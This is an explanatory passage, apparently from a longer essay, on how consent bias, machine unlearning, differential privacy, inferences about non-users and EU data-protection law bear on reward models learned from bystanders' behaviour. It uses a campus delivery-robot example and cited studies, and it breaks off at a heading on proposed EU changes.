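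The mothers who opted in were older, better educated and richer than those who didn't. Mothers with a university education were over three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. Under opt-out, the study found no significant differences in age, education or income. But an opt-out system counts a mother who never opened the letter as willing, so its better coverage comes partly from people who made no choice.

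The way researchers ask also matters. In the studies that required people to opt in, 57% agreed when asked by post, 86% when asked in person or by telephone, and 90% when the question was part of hospital admission. These studies involved different patients and requests, so the method of asking may not explain the whole difference.

Geneva's hospitals wrote to 44,819 recent patients asking to use their records for research, and 23% signed. *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) compared those who signed with those who never replied. It left out patients who refused, which makes the percentages below slightly higher.

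| Patients | Share who signed |
|---|---|
| Swiss | 32% |
| Other nationalities | 20% |
| French speakers | 29% |
| Speakers of languages without a translated form | 15% |
| With cancer | 40% |
| With dementia | 20% |
| Women | 26% |
| Men | 27% |

A system that learned only from patients who signed a consent form would underrepresent foreigners and people with dementia, but it would have about the right balance of men and women. The death rates were also nearly equal, since 2.0% of those who signed later died, compared with 1.9% of those who didn't reply. A death rate estimated only from those who signed would therefore be off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though it would leave out most patients.

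The direction of the bias varies. In Geneva, people with more illnesses were more likely to consent, while at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina, the patients who consented were healthier. For *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) had permission to study the records of all 2,202 patients having a first prostate biopsy. Staff had also asked these patients to join a separate study, and 56% gave written consent. The biopsy found cancer in 58% of those who consented and 69% of the others. A study limited to consenting patients would have reported a cancer rate of 58% instead of the 63% found among all patients.

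Weighting by the obvious characteristics would not have fixed this. The two groups had the same median age, 64, and nearly the same proportion of Black patients. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, race, test results and prostate size, the difference in cancer risk grew. These real data show the same problem as the town's age groups. But the separate study asked for blood as well as records, so it may have deterred people who would have agreed to share records alone.

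Zheng and colleagues also describe an earlier review of 17 studies, which found differences between people who did and didn't consent but no consistent pattern. Of the 15 studies that reported age, seven found no age difference. A developer therefore can't apply a correction from one group of people to another.

Asking for consent also costs money. *Ethical issues in implementation research* cites a Canadian disease register that spent a quarter of its budget on seeking consent and reached 50.6% participation.

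### App tracking and the price of data

Consent to commercial tracking is closer to the consent a company would need for a learned reward. Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* explains that apps could previously track anyone who hadn't opted out.

The marketing news site PPC Land reports that 11% to 15% of users agreed at first. By early 2026 the average was 38% among users who saw the question, according to Adjust, a company that measures app advertising. Another measurement company, AppsFlyer, found higher rates in 2025, with just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK. These figures suggest that between a third and a half of people agree when an app asks, but they don't show how those people differ from the rest.

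The consent rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 adults in the United States and United Kingdom either the prompt Apple requires other companies to use or the one it uses for its own personalized ads. Agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the required prompt than with Apple's own. A "no" may therefore reflect the wording as well as a settled view about data.

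Paying people for their data changes who agrees to share it. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would want for sharing their data, and about a fifth wanted more than $100. The people who would accept less were younger, poorer and less educated, so a company that paid little for data would overrepresent the groups that the Australian researchers underrepresented.

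The same people were also more easily swayed by how the offer was presented, such as whether sharing was the default. A company that chose the presentation that collected the most data could therefore make the bias worse. On average, switching to the least biased presentation at the same price reduced the bias by 46.5% and the amount of data by only 7.7%. That looks like a good trade, but a company has to know about the bias to choose it.

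### Paying a representative group

Supporters of leaving out people who haven't consented can reply that a developer could recruit and pay people who match the population instead of relying on volunteers. In the town, if everyone in a random sample of 100 people took part, the percentage wanting quiet would usually be within about 10 points of the true 40%. Among the 380 people who agreed to share their data, it was 21%.

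*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier dataset in which 115 raters made all 169,352 comparisons. PRISM, a later dataset designed to be more diverse, has 1,500 raters from 75 countries. But according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), over 65% of them are white and over 40% come from the United States or United Kingdom. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that they are English-speaking online workers, with only one African country represented.

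Leaving people out matters more for some groups than for others. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom to compare 28 chatbots, and weighted the results to match census data. A chatbot's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A panel with too few older people would therefore distort the ranking more than one with the wrong political balance. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to paid participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

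They paid £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes. If each person took part once, that comes to about £53,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Zhang and colleagues paid more, $28 to $90 an hour, for 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. If each comparison took three minutes, they paid about $330,000 to $1 million in total. The WorldPM researchers built 15 million comparisons from forum votes. Paying people to make that many, at the same hourly rates and three minutes each, would cost $21 million to $68 million.

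| Data | Amount | Who can be in it |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues | 119,890 judgments | paid participants in two countries |
| Zhang and colleagues | 233,319 comparisons | paid raters in five countries |
| WorldPM | 15 million comparisons | people who vote on Stack Exchange |
| Google Maps | 110 million trips | people who drive with navigation on |

A developer can learn how a population divides on a general question without data from millions of people, but it may need that many for local details. No affordable panel could drive every road in Cairo often enough to show which shortcuts work. Passive observation is much better at this, which is a strong reason to use it for maps.

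Passive observation also has selection bias, because it misses people who stay away from the lawn, don't drive or don't vote on forums. A Stanford course gives the example of an assistant that learns from conference reviews. If it learns mostly from the busiest reviewers, it leaves out junior researchers, people with caring responsibilities and those who write more slowly in English. The assistant then helps them less, so they use it less and supply even less data. In the course's simple model, a 10% advantage for one group grows to 40% after 15 rounds. The course suggests setting a minimum number of people from each group, which a developer can do with paid recruits but not with people who happen to walk past.

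Recruitment also leaves people out. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough participants on Prolific in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to test their chatbots there. Their training data came instead from a survey of representative samples in 92 countries, conducted mostly face to face. They used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons. The survey reaches people whom online panels miss, but its respondents had agreed to answer questions about their values, not to direct a chatbot.

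Even a representative panel can choose only from the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that they varied widely in the values they preferred in a chatbot's answers. The English answers of 21 language models covered only 41% of those preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised that share to 60%. Without such a step, a religious rater may have to choose among four secular answers.

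Paid recruits have also all agreed to take part, so matching them to the public by age and ethnicity doesn't fix the problem that Zheng and colleagues found among the veterans. For the lawn, the university could draw 100 names from its lists of students and staff, which include the groundskeeper and people who avoid the robots. Suppose 67 agree to take part and 40 of them want robots kept off the grass. The number who want this among all 100 could be anywhere from 40, if none of the 33 who refused do, to 73, if all of them do. The university could narrow that range by persuading some of the 33 to answer a single anonymous question, even if they still refuse to let a robot learn from their walks.

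## Can a person be taken out of a learned reward?

The university might promise the people who refuse that its robot won't learn from them. This is easy if the camera never films them, but many people object only after it has filmed them or after a robot has learned from the footage. An engineer can delete their records before training or try to undo their effect afterwards. She can also limit in advance how much any one record can affect the learned reward.

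### Deleting records before training

Suppose a woman who walked around the lawn asks the university to leave her out before the engineer has calculated the reward. The engineer deletes one walk, which leaves 74 people who went around and 25 who cut across. With β = 1, the reward gap falls from ln(75/25), or 1.099, to ln(74/25), or 1.085, which is what the robot would have learned if the woman had stayed at home.

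Deletion works well at the dataset stage because a training dataset is a list of records. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that engineers can search this list like a database, but can't search a trained model that way, since nobody can identify which of its numbers hold one person's data.

A person's records can be harder to find than to delete. Google removed identifying details from the 110 million trips it used for Maps. This protects the drivers but also makes it hard for a driver to have her own trips taken out.

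A person also leaves traces in other people's records. If two students at the campus intersection stepped aside for the woman, their recorded paths still curve around where she stood after the engineer deletes her track.

### Removing a record after training

If the robot has already learned from the woman's walk, the engineer can delete the walk and train again from scratch. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call retraining the gold standard, but that it is often too expensive for large models. Thousands of people may ask to have their data removed at different times. A company can handle many requests in one run, but each training run of the Google Maps model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. Machine unlearning is the search for ways to get the same result with less computation.

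Unlearning is easy in the lawn example because the reward depends on only two totals. The engineer subtracts 1 from the first and recalculates. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) extends this idea to a system that learns by trial and error. In the paper's example, an online shop recommends items based on a customer's last few choices, and she either accepts a recommendation or picks something else. The program keeps running totals of what happened in each situation.

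They call unlearning exact if every possible result is as likely as it would have been had a dummy customer taken the real one's place from the start. Using a dummy instead of leaving the place empty keeps the running totals in order.

To make this cheap, the program adds random noise to its totals, so that the result would usually have been the same without any particular customer. The number ρ (rho) is the most that replacing one customer can change the probability of any result. When a customer asks to leave, the program can usually keep what it has and only occasionally needs to retrain. The expected cost, as a fraction of full retraining, is about:

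ρ × √(ln T)

Here T is the number of customers. With a million customers and ρ = 0.01, unlearning one customer takes roughly 4% as much computation as retraining. The engineer can lower ρ further, but this takes more noise, so customers get worse recommendations while the program learns. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that no method with the same ρ can do much better.

The proof covers programs with a limited list of situations and actions. It also treats each visit as a separate customer, so someone who shops every week for a year would count as 52 people. The program observes its reward directly, as sales, whereas a reward model has to estimate its reward from people's choices.

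The definition is very hard to meet when users affect one another. Suppose Ana's clicks on a video app put chess videos in Ben's feed, and Ana then asks the app to remove her. Under the definition, the app should end up as if Ben had never seen those videos, but the company has no record of how he would have reacted to different ones.

### Reversing the training of a reward model

Work on removing data from reward models is scarce, and the clearest example had a different purpose. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve a chatbot's bad answers by finding the comparisons that had caused them.

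Researchers trained chatbots in the usual way, had them answer 500 prompts, and judged about a quarter of the answers unsatisfactory. One chatbot advised a user who had a job interview at a coffee shop to wear leggings or high-rise jeans. The researchers traced this partly to a comparison in which somebody asked about comfortable casual pants and a rater preferred the answer that suggested leggings. The rater's choice was reasonable, but the reward model applied it to the wrong situation.

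The researchers then ran the reward model's training backwards on the comparisons they had identified, making those choices less probable under the model. Finally, they used the adjusted reward model to train the chatbot further on the prompts it had answered badly. For the smallest chatbot, they reversed the training on 1,073 of 44,800 comparisons. Its win rate against a version without preference training, as judged by a separate reward model, rose from 68.3% to 76.4%.

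This is a good way to repair a chatbot, but it wouldn't satisfy a rater who wanted to leave. Liu and colleagues decided against retraining without the comparisons, partly because that would also remove the good effects those comparisons had on other answers. They kept the chatbot close to its old behavior on prompts it had answered well, but a rater who wanted to leave would want the good effects removed too.

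It is also hard to know when to stop reversing the training. In the lawn example, the woman asked the university to forget her, and the engineer could reverse the training on her walk until the gap fell from 1.099 to 1.085. But the engineer would know that target only if she had retrained without the walk. If she stops early, some of the woman's influence remains. Each further step makes going around less probable, so if she continues too long, the gap drops below zero and the robot prefers to drive over the grass that the woman avoided.

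Some methods called unlearning leave the learned information in place and change only what the system does with it. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and argue that people confuse it with removal. Suppression can also draw attention to the person it was meant to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a chatbot to prefer declining over giving the answer it is supposed to forget. If the chatbot talks about most people in a town but always declines to discuss one of them, anyone can guess that this person asked to be forgotten.

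### Limiting every record in advance

Differential privacy avoids the need to find anyone's records later, because it limits the effect of every record from the beginning. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results E:

P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

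ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001. The limit applies in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. With ε = 0.5 and δ close to zero, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the robot would have a 20% chance of learning to cross the grass with the woman's walk left out of the data, including the walk could raise that chance to at most about 33%.

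But the woman may have crossed the campus ten times. Applying the definition once for each walk multiplies ε by ten, so the guarantee for all her walks together is much weaker.

| Records from one person | ε for the person | Largest factor | Highest a 20% chance could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 89% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 99.5% |

The allowance δ also grows, from 0.00001 to about 0.002 for ten records. These are worst cases, and ten walks would rarely have nearly that much effect. Still, users learn very little from a company's advertised ε = 0.5 unless the company also says whether the figure applies to a record or a person.

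The engineer can meet the definition at the lawn by adding noise to the count of walks that went around. Changing one walk changes the count by at most 1, so the guarantee holds with δ = 0 if she draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak, with scale 1/ε. For ε = 0.5, the noise is between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. To protect a person with up to ten walks equally well, she needs ten times as much noise. The table assumes that three quarters of walks go around, so the gap without noise is 1.10.

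| Walks recorded | What the guarantee covers | Range of the learned gap, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | one walk | 0.80 to 1.45 |
| 100 | one person's ten walks | −1.7 to no upper limit |
| 10,000 | one walk | 1.10 to 1.10 |
| 10,000 | one person's ten walks | 1.07 to 1.13 |

Adding enough noise to protect a whole person reduces the estimate's accuracy only slightly when there are 10,000 walks, but makes the estimate useless when there are 100. The most information is therefore lost about small groups. If five wheelchair users depend on a ramp, noise of up to 6 can hide them completely, whether or not they want to be hidden. An engineer who used this method to protect bystanders' privacy could make the robot worse at protecting wheelchair users' access to the ramp.

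### A private reward model

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies differential privacy to the comparisons used to train chatbots. Many earlier methods protect only the person's choice between two answers. That may be enough for a paid rater, but a user's question can reveal much more than her choice. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer with Parkinson's disease who asks about changing medication. Their method protects the question and both answers as well as the choice.

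1. The engineer builds a reward model in the usual way, by adding a small final layer to a language model, but keeps the language model itself fixed.
2. She trains only that layer. At each step, the program limits how far any one comparison can move the layer's weights, then adds random noise.
3. The language model writes several answers to a new question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

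The third step doesn't weaken the guarantee. It uses the reward model but not the original comparisons, so it can't reveal more about them than the reward model already does.

Cho and Sun add the noise to the reward model because a chatbot is much harder to train privately. When a chatbot gives an answer a very low probability, a single comparison involving that answer can produce a huge adjustment. The engineer has to shrink such adjustments, which distorts the training. Adjustments to the reward model's small final layer have a fixed upper limit, so she rarely has to shrink them.

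They trained on 32,000 comparisons and tested on 8,000 others, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Chatbot trained privately on the comparisons | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model, then private chatbot training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The method is clearly better than the other two, but all three are private, so the table doesn't show how much privacy reduces accuracy. Quadrupling ε raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Cho and Sun think the fixed language model is limiting accuracy, which would mean the noise matters less.

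Their theory supports the same conclusion. The loss in quality from privacy, relative to the ordinary error from limited data, is roughly 1/(nε²), where n is the number of comparisons. With 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, that is 1/8,000. To give a person with ten records the same protection, an engineer could set ε to 0.05 for each record, which would raise the ratio to 1/80. The formula leaves out constants that could be large, and it assumes that people's preferences fit a simple weighted sum of features. But it suggests that, when there is plenty of data, protecting all of a person's records may reduce quality only slightly. With less data, the noise matters more. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, the method fell short of the best possible result by about 0.043 with ε = 1 and 0.020 with ε = 2.

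The guarantee doesn't cover everyone whose information is involved. The underlying language model learned from other people's text, and Cho and Sun treat it as public. Users can also ask about other people. In one test conversation, a user asks for the home address and phone number of a company's founder. If a thousand users asked about him, he would appear in a thousand records, and even a guarantee for each user wouldn't limit what the reward model learned about him from all those records together.

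### What other people reveal

A system can also learn about someone who appears in no record. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) measured how much a Twitter user's contacts reveal about what she will write. They collected about 31 million posts from 927 users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most often.

One study estimated how often a perfect program could guess a user's next word, without building a program to predict posts. It measured how much the order of words in earlier posts reduces the uncertainty about later ones. Users had vocabularies of around 5,000 words, but given a user's own past posts, the typical uncertainty was like choosing among about 100 equally likely words. A perfect program would guess correctly about 53% of the time from those posts.

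Posts from 8 or 9 contacts were enough to match that figure without any of the user's own. Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated beyond 15 contacts and estimated that accuracy could reach at most 60.8% from contacts alone and 64.0% from contacts and the user together. The ratio of these limits gives the study's best-known result, that about 95% of the attainable accuracy is available without the user's data.

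This figure is an upper limit on how accurately any program could predict a user's words, and it relies on extending a curve beyond the data. Much of it doesn't depend on friendship. When the researchers replaced each user's contacts with random strangers, the limit was still 51.2%, or 80% of the attainable accuracy, because people use the same common phrases and discuss the same news. Real contacts added about 10 percentage points. Predicting someone's words also falls far short of knowing what they want. The users in the study were all active on Twitter and their contacts had been talking with them, so someone who had never joined might be harder to predict.

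Some companies ask users to share their phone contacts, which can include people who have never signed up. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) studied whether a company could use these lists to predict those people's traits. A file of such predictions is often called a shadow profile.

Guesses about people who aren't in the data are hard to check, so Garcia used archived data from Friendster, a social network that had shut down. According to his lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, the data covered the first 20 million users, of whom 3 million had public profiles. He tried to predict people's sexual orientation and relationship status from members who had joined before them, then checked the predictions against the profiles they later created. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their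 contacts, and the two effects strengthened each other.

Everyone in this test eventually joined, so the results may not hold for people who never join. The data also didn't show which members had shared their contacts, so Garcia had to assume different rates of sharing. Greenemeier reports in *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts* that Garcia stresses he showed only that companies could create shadow profiles, not that they do.

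Earlier studies support the Friendster result, though little of that support is independent. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (2012), Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues predicted whether two non-members who were both contacts of the same member knew each other. They used samples of Facebook data and had to simulate how the network grew. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014), which Garcia co-wrote, also used Friendster and found that predictions of sexual orientation were more accurate for people who had many friends and whose friends were alike.

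In the main follow-up, *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) guessed where people lived before they joined Twitter by taking the most common city among friends who had already joined and used its phone app. They got the city right 32% of the time. Half the guesses were within 69 kilometers, compared with about 6,300 kilometers for guesses based on random users. This is a weak baseline because the random users came from all over the world, so just knowing someone's country would have been a big improvement. But the study used an active network, and it again found that people with more friends on it were easier to locate.

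These predictions work because friends tend to be alike. Maria, for example, has never used the restaurant app but is in the address books of five users who like quiet places. Suppose half of all people like quiet places, and each friend has a 70% chance of sharing her taste, independently of the others. One friend who likes quiet places makes it 70% likely that she does too. Five such friends multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, which makes it nearly 99% likely. Real friends also resemble one another, so five of them provide less evidence than this, but an app could still predict her taste fairly confidently without any information from her.

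None of the three methods would prevent this. Maria has no record for an engineer to delete before training or to unlearn afterwards. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result, but the app's conclusion about Maria doesn't depend on a record of hers. Even with the noise that the guarantee requires, the app could learn from millions of users that friends tend to have similar tastes, and then apply that rule to her. Bogen and colleagues make the related point that an engineer can delete particular records but not a pattern that the model has learned from many others.

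### Being used and being judged

A person can therefore stop contributing to a learned reward and still be subject to what a machine infers from it about people like her. The woman at the lawn and Maria may both say they want nothing to do with a machine, but they need different things from it.

If the woman objects to being used without being asked, removing her walk before training gives her nearly everything she wants. Exact unlearning would come close, although the robot may already have acted on her walk for months. Differential privacy doesn't meet her objection, because the university still uses her walk and only limits its effect. Setting ε and δ to zero wouldn't help. Changing one record could then make no difference, and since any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, the robot would learn nothing from anybody. A small ε might satisfy someone who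 minds only if her own walk visibly affects the result.

Maria objects to an app inferring what she likes, whether the evidence comes from her or her friends. To prevent that, the company would have to stop her friends from sharing their own tastes, or at least their contacts. She has a reasonable claim over an address book entry with her name in it, but it would be much harder to justify letting her veto what five other people say about restaurants.

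Leaving can even make the learned reward worse for the person who leaves. In the town split over quiet streets, each person who wanted quiet but refused to share her data pushed the learned reward further toward fast routes, and the planner could still send traffic past her home. Someone in that position has a reason to contribute more data, unless she also objects to being used.

The objection to drawing conclusions about strangers is much stronger when the trait is private, as with sexual orientation on Friendster, or when a wrong guess harms the person. Nobody needs protection from a robot's assumption that people dislike being hit, even though it applies to everyone the robot meets. A company can limit what its system infers and how it uses the result, for example by banning guesses about sexual orientation or by recommending restaurants only to people who ask. These limits are forms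 of suppression, so they can leak or fail, but they address Maria's complaint in a way that deleting records doesn't. Rights to erasure and objection in data-protection law raise the same difficulty as deletion, because a request about one's own data may not affect a conclusion drawn from other people's data.

The company could also let Maria correct its guess. If she likes noisy places, she could tell the app, and it would stop sending her friends to quiet ones when she joins them for dinner. But she would first have to learn that the company had made a guess about her, and then give information about herself to a company she had chosen to avoid.

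## What the law says about data on third parties

The company behind the restaurant app has Maria's name and phone number from her friends' address books. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what the company may do with them. It applies to personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, whether or not that person is a customer. Maria therefore has rights against a company she has never dealt with.

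Data can be personal even without a name. If a numbered track starts at the same dormitory at 8:40 every weekday and ends at the same lecture hall, anyone who knows the student's timetable could work out whose it is.

### Where the household exemption stops

The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal or household reasons, so someone who films a birthday party for the family album doesn't owe the guests a privacy notice.

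The EU's Court of Justice reads the GDPR's exemption for personal or household activities narrowly. In 2003, it refused to apply it to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, because anyone on the internet could read the page. In 2014, it refused to apply it to František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. Somebody had been breaking his windows, and the court accepted that this could count in his favor, but he still had to justify the filming under data-protection law. Both cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which contained much the same exemption.

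The exemption also covers only individuals. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. The GDPR probably doesn't apply when a family's robot films a visitor and the footage never leaves the house. But a manufacturer that copies such footage to its own servers to improve its robots needs a legal basis for using the visitor's data, and the family can't consent on her behalf.

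### Using data without consent

The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, and consent is only one of them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, confirmed in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that no basis ranks above the others. A company that learns from bystanders has no contract with them and hasn't asked for their consent, so it would usually rely on "legitimate interest". This basis has a three-part test:

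1. The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users.
2. The company must need the data for that purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people in the data must not override the company's interest.

Suppose the campus lawn is in the EU and belongs to a private university, since a public one generally can't use legitimate interest as the legal basis for its official tasks. Finding out whether delivery robots should cross the lawn is a clear aim, but "improving our AI" might be too vague.

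The university would have more trouble with the second part. The reward gap depends only on how many people took each route, and someone with a hand counter could collect those totals without recording anyone. The university could justify video only if it needed something counting can't provide, such as the exact paths people took along the edge of the grass.

The third part depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. Relevant factors include what the company told them, whether they have any relationship with it, where the data came from and how else the model might be used. Students on a lawn expect to be seen by other students and perhaps by a security camera, but few would expect their behavior to train a robot. The university could improve its case by deleting the video within an hour. The EDPB warns that measures the GDPR already requires don't count as extra protection, so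 the university would get no credit for storing the footage securely.

The company carries out this test itself, before it starts, and doesn't need a regulator's approval. A regulator might disagree later, but often only after somebody complains, and people who don't know about the data are unlikely to complain.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company also needs one of a limited list of exceptions, such as explicit consent, to use it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive* (2020) add that a company can create sensitive data by inference. The stricter rules would therefore cover a guess about someone's sexual orientation based on her friends, like those Garcia tested on Friendster. They may also cover a robot that recognizes a white cane to give a blind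 student more room, which would make it legally harder to protect her.

### Notice, objection and erasure

In the EU, a company that collects data directly from someone must inform them at the time. Regulators treat filming and sensor tracking as direct collection, so a university that tracks people on its lawn would need a sign there. A company that gets data from somebody else normally has up to a month to inform the people it describes, and must tell them where the data came from. It doesn't have to contact them individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must still protect their interests, for example by publishing a notice.

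A total of 40 upvotes on a Stack Exchange answer doesn't identify any of the voters. If a developer receives only vote totals, the voters probably have no GDPR rights against it, even though their votes determined which answer it labeled as better. The person who wrote the answer may well have such rights, because her text and alias could identify her.

When a company relies on legitimate interest, people in the data have a right to object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling grounds that override their interests. A student would have a strong objection if her track showed her visiting a clinic every Tuesday, but might not if she simply disliked robots.

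A person can also demand that a company erase her data, for example if her objection succeeds, if the company no longer needs the data or if it collected the data unlawfully. But a company that can't tell which records are hers doesn't have to gather more information to find out. She can help by supplying details, such as the minute she crossed the lawn.

Together, these rights work like an opt-out system. The South Australian trial of consent letters suggests that a company relying on legitimate interest to learn from bystanders could expect to keep most of them in its data, including those who never saw the notice.

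### Silent parties in payment data

The European Data Protection Board has considered in detail one kind of bystander, which it calls a silent party. Suppose Ana uses a budgeting app that collects her bank transactions, and her tenant Ben pays her rent every month. The app handles Ben's account number and the amounts he pays, although he has never used it.

The app can't show Ana her income without handling Ben's payments. The EDPB accepts that the company may have a legitimate interest in handling them, because it needs the data to perform its contract with Ana. Ben's reasonable expectations limit how much of his data the company may handle. The company must also take technical measures to prevent other uses of the data, and should encrypt it where feasible.

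The company may not use Ben's data for any other purpose, such as marketing, unless EU or national law provides for it. For example, the law might require a payment company to keep certain records.

The GDPR sometimes allows a company to reuse data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. The EDPB rules this out for silent parties such as Ben, for several reasons. He has no relationship with the company, can't reasonably expect it to reuse his data, and may not know which company has it. The company has the data only because it serves Ana, and marketing to Ben is unrelated to that. The data is also financial, which makes misuse more harmful.

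The company can't solve the problem by asking Ben for consent, either. The EDPB calls his consent "legally not feasible", because the company would have to process his data to ask him, and it has no legal basis for doing that. Although one polite message would hardly harm Ben, letting companies use silent parties' data to seek their consent would give apps an excuse to contact a stranger after every payment.

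### An analogy with learned rewards

The silent-party guidance applies to payment services, so it doesn't bind a company that trains robots. It is relevant to learned rewards only by analogy, though the two situations have a lot in common.

| | Payment app | Home robot, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ana | the robot's owner |
| Silent party | Ben, who pays her rent | a visitor |
| Use that serves the customer | showing Ana her income | carrying a tray without bumping into the visitor |
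| Further use | marketing to Ben | learning a reward for all the company's robots from the visitor's movements |

By analogy, the robot could detect the visitor and avoid her, but the company couldn't keep the footage to learn how close robots should come to people in general. SACHRP, the US advisory committee on human research protections, makes a similar distinction for research.

The analogy fits Maria best. Her friends might want to know which of their contacts already use the app, and the app would have to check her number against a list to tell them. But she has no reason to expect the app to also guess her taste in food and use that guess to rank restaurants. The analogy fits Google Maps drivers worst, because they are Google's own users.

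A robot company would have good arguments against applying the guidance. The EDPB's strict conclusion rests partly on payment law, which separately bars these services from using data for anything but the service the customer requested, and no such rule covers home robots. The company could also point to the 2024 opinion, in which the EDPB accepts that developing an AI model can be a legitimate interest. It would then have to pass the three-part test for the visitor's data. The reasons against reusing Ben's data would also count against the company, but they would be weighed with other factors and would not automatically prohibit the use.

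### When a trained reward is still personal data

If a learned reward is personal data, the people it concerns may have a right to have it corrected or erased. The GDPR doesn't apply if the reward is anonymous.

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB said no, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people it learned from, or that a query would produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They judge each case separately, based on the company's documentation.

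Even a very simple reward can reveal something about a person when somebody compares two versions of it. The lawn reward is a single number based on 100 walks, and nobody could learn anything about a particular walker from 1.1 alone. But suppose the university publishes the gap to three decimal places, then publishes it again after deleting a woman's walk at her request. If the gap falls from 1.099 to 1.085, she must have walked around, because deleting a walk across the grass would have raised it to 1.139. Anyone who knew about her request would then know which way she went.

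In Google's largest reward model, the reward for a busy road reflects thousands of drivers, but the reward for a lane leading to a single house might depend on one family's trips. That reward could be personal data if outsiders could read it. Google makes the rewards harder to read by keeping them on its servers and showing users only routes. The EDPB says that regulators may expect different levels of testing for public models and for models that only a company's employees can use.

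Chandra and colleagues fitted separate weights for each pedestrian, and these are more revealing. If somebody could link a track number to a student, her weights would be personal data, just as a note about her habits would be.

A reward model for chatbots is harder to judge. It returns only a score, so it can't reproduce someone's forum post, but a person who already had the post might find that the model gave it an unusually high score, which would suggest that the post was in the training data. The EDPB mentions this kind of test, called membership inference, as a risk to consider. Differential privacy limits this risk, so a company that used it with a small ε for each person would have a much stronger case that its reward model was anonymous.

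The EDPB also considers what happens if a company trained a model on data it had no right to use.

| After the unlawful training | Effect on using the model |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the same company uses it | Regulators decide case by case whether the use is unlawful too |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | The other company should have checked whether the training was lawful |
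| The model is truly anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect it |

The last row matters most for bystanders. A company could film people unlawfully, learn an anonymous reward from the footage and keep using that reward in its robots. A regulator could still act against the company for the filming. But the GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so it would give the people in the footage no claim over the robots' behavior, even though they had influenced it.

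This makes sense for a law about personal data, because a model poses little risk to a person's privacy if nobody can identify her in it. But it doesn't help someone who objects that a company used her behavior without asking.

### The EU's proposed changes

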